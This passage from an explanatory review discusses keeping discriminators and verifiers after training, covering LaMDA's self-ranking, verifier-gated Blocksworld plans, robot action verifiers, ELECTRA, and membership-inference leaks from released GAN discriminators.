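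Li and colleagues instead used a discriminator that takes the whole clip as input and gives it a single score. When they limited the discriminator to past frames or had it score each frame separately, the static videos returned. To use the better discriminator on a live stream, a service would have to hold back each stretch of video until it was complete. A discriminator limited to past frames would avoid the delay but would be more likely to miss static video.

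### Discriminators in released files

Some developers release the discriminator even though it isn't needed to generate outputs. Nvidia's files for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small datasets, contain both networks. The general-purpose release of HiFi-GAN, a speech vocoder, includes the discriminator so that others can adapt the model to new data. Both releases support the kind of fine-tuning in which an old discriminator has proved useful.

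Developers who start from a diffusion model may need the old discriminator less. When Lin and colleagues moved from images to video, they kept the generator they had trained on images but replaced the discriminator with a fresh copy of the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues' bedroom experiment gave its worst result when an old generator was paired with a new discriminator, but that discriminator started with random weights, whereas a copy of a diffusion model already contains useful features of images and video. Lin and colleagues don't report results with the old discriminator, so it might have worked as well or better.

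Li and colleagues also built their discriminator from a video diffusion model, the publicly available Wan 2.1. Anyone with a suitable diffusion model, real videos and enough computing power can do the same. Lin and colleagues used 1,024 H100 GPUs for their video training.

### A chatbot that ranked its own replies

Google's 137-billion-parameter chatbot model LaMDA kept using its judge after training. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a single network that both wrote the replies and judged them. Its developers trained it to predict how people would rate a reply for safety and for quality, meaning whether it made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting.

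To answer a user, the model generated several candidate replies and dropped any whose predicted safety was below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and returned the highest-scoring one. For example, a bland reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.0. A livelier one with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 3.6 and wins, even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

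This design needs no separate judge network in memory. The model has already processed the conversation and the reply by the time it rates them, so each rating takes only a few more tokens. Most of the extra computation comes from generating the candidates. Before this fine-tuning, the model drew 16 candidates for each reply and ranked them by length and by the probabilities it assigned them.

The developers also used the ratings to improve the generator. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue and fine-tuned the model on the 800,000 that rated well. Safety and quality both improved, but the reported gains appear to combine the effects of better training data and of ranking replies during use. It is therefore unclear how much worse the chatbot would have done if it had returned its first reply.

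Developers of current chatbots often describe how they used reward models in training, but they seldom disclose whether a reward model also ranks several replies before the user sees one. Users can't tell whether a reply was the only sample or the best of several. LaMDA shows that ranking is feasible in a large chatbot, but it dates from 2022 and is weak evidence of how common the practice is now.

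### A verifier that approves every plan

Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, argues explicitly for keeping a verifier after training. He is interested in office workflows, where a program can check whether a plan includes every required task in a permitted order. His main experiment used Blocksworld, a standard set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model had to replan after the blocks changed position partway through its original plan.

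Salas let Qwen3-14B reason at length about some of these puzzles and used VAL, an existing plan-checking program, to select 24 valid plans. He then trained the same model on those plans to answer without the long reasoning. On 80 new puzzles, the number of plans that VAL accepted on the first attempt rose from 1 to 57. In eight repeat training runs, each tested three times, that number ranged from 45 to 70.

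Even in the best test, 10 plans were invalid, so Salas has the trained model propose plans while the verifier still decides whether to accept them. A rejected plan can go back for another attempt, or it can go to a different system or a person.

The trained model took about 1/56 as long as the version that reasoned at length. If a service sent only the 23 of 80 plans that were rejected to the slow version, and the check took almost no time, the average time would be less than a third of what it would be using the slow version for everything. The slow version solved only 30 of the 80 puzzles in one attempt, so some plans would still need another method.

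The verifier was less clearly useful for choosing training examples. In a separate comparison, Salas let the model choose its own examples, and 20 of its 24 choices were valid. Across eight training runs, VAL's choices led to clearly better results in two, clearly worse results in one and no clear difference in five.

VAL is also an exact, rule-based program, so a policy can't fool it the way it can fool a learned judge. Salas's argument applies to a learned verifier only if the verifier is accurate on the finished policy's outputs. His results come from one researcher's puzzle experiments and don't show how the system would perform in a real workplace.

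### Robots that choose before acting

A robot can't simply try again after an action breaks something, so some verifiers choose an action before the robot moves. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) includes several of these in its survey of about 150 verifiers for robots. RoboMonkey generates variations on the policy's proposed action and uses a learned verifier to pick one. The error in the chosen action falls as the number of candidates grows. V-GPS uses a value network to rerank short sequences of actions, and KnowNo asks a person for help when several actions still look plausible.

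These systems show that a learned judge can be useful while a robot operates, but they are weaker evidence for keeping the judge that trained the policy. V-GPS and another system, RoVer, add a verifier to a finished policy without changing the policy's weights, so a developer who had discarded every judge from training could still use this approach.

RECAP is another way to transfer a judge's knowledge into the generator. During training, a value network marks which recorded behaviour was better, and the policy learns from both good and bad examples with the mark as an extra input. When the robot operates, the developer sets that input to request good behaviour, so the value network doesn't have to score each action. Wan and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the amount of work completed and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest household tasks.

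A policy can also choose among its own actions. MG-Select hides the robot's state and the language instruction from the policy and measures how much this changes the probability of each candidate action. It then picks the action that depended most on those two inputs. The basic version needs no separate judge. But such scores measure how the policy responds to its inputs, not whether the task will succeed, so a familiar mistake can still score well. Throughout their survey, Wan and colleagues find that verifiers that need less compute and time give less trustworthy scores.

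### When the discriminator is the product

*ELECTRA* (2020) discarded the generator and kept the discriminator because the model was meant to analyse text for tasks such as classification, not write it. During training, the generator filled in hidden words, and the discriminator judged whether each word matched the original. If the original was "The plumber fixed the sink" and the generator produced "The plumber sold the sink", the discriminator should mark "sold" as a replacement.

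Although ELECTRA resembles a GAN, its generator was trained only to predict the hidden words, not to fool the discriminator. Training it to fool the discriminator with reinforcement learning gave worse results. Because the standard generator wasn't trained to hide its mistakes, ELECTRA provides little evidence about whether the discriminator left over from a real GAN would be as useful. It does show that learning to detect replaced words can teach a network features that are useful for other tasks.

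### Revealing the training data

Releasing a discriminator can also expose the data used to train it. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested whether someone with a copy of the discriminator could work out which images it was trained on. This attack, called membership inference, can be harmful even if the attacker already has the images. For example, one of their GANs was trained only on eye scans from people with moderate to advanced diabetic eye disease, so knowing that someone's scan was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

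The attack needs no further training. In one test, a GAN had been trained on a random 1,323 of 13,233 face photographs. Hayes and colleagues scored all the photographs with the GAN's discriminator and guessed that the 1,323 with the highest scores were the training images. Random guessing would find about 10% of the training images.

Hayes and colleagues also tried an attack without the original discriminator. They trained a new GAN on images from the original generator, then used the new GAN's discriminator to score the photographs. The table shows the share of training images that each attack found. DCGAN+VAE and BEGAN are two other GAN designs.

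| Model and images | With the original discriminator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 100% | 40% |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 37% |
| DCGAN+VAE, faces | 100% | 38% |
| DCGAN+VAE, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 20% |
| BEGAN, faces | 62% | not tested |
| BEGAN, CIFAR-10 | 19% | not tested |

Discarding the discriminator therefore reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. The attack in the middle column requires the discriminator's weights or its scores for images the attacker chooses. A company that keeps the discriminator on its own servers and uses it only to rank outputs takes a smaller risk than one that publishes it.

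These GANs had trained for hundreds of passes through small datasets, which makes memorisation easier. Leakage also varies a lot between models. Chow and colleagues tried the same attack on MuseGAN, which composes music as grids of notes. Half of the data had been used for training, and the attack found 50.36% of the training pieces on average, about the same as guessing.

Chow and colleagues then trained another copy of MuseGAN for ten times as long on a tenth of the data, expecting more memorisation. The attack found 11% of the training examples on average and 13.4% at best. This was slightly better than chance, since guessing would now find only about 10%, though Chow and colleagues call the result worse. They had little computing power and no pretrained model to test, so a better-trained MuseGAN might leak more. Hayes and colleagues suggest that companies run such attacks on their own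 models before giving others access.
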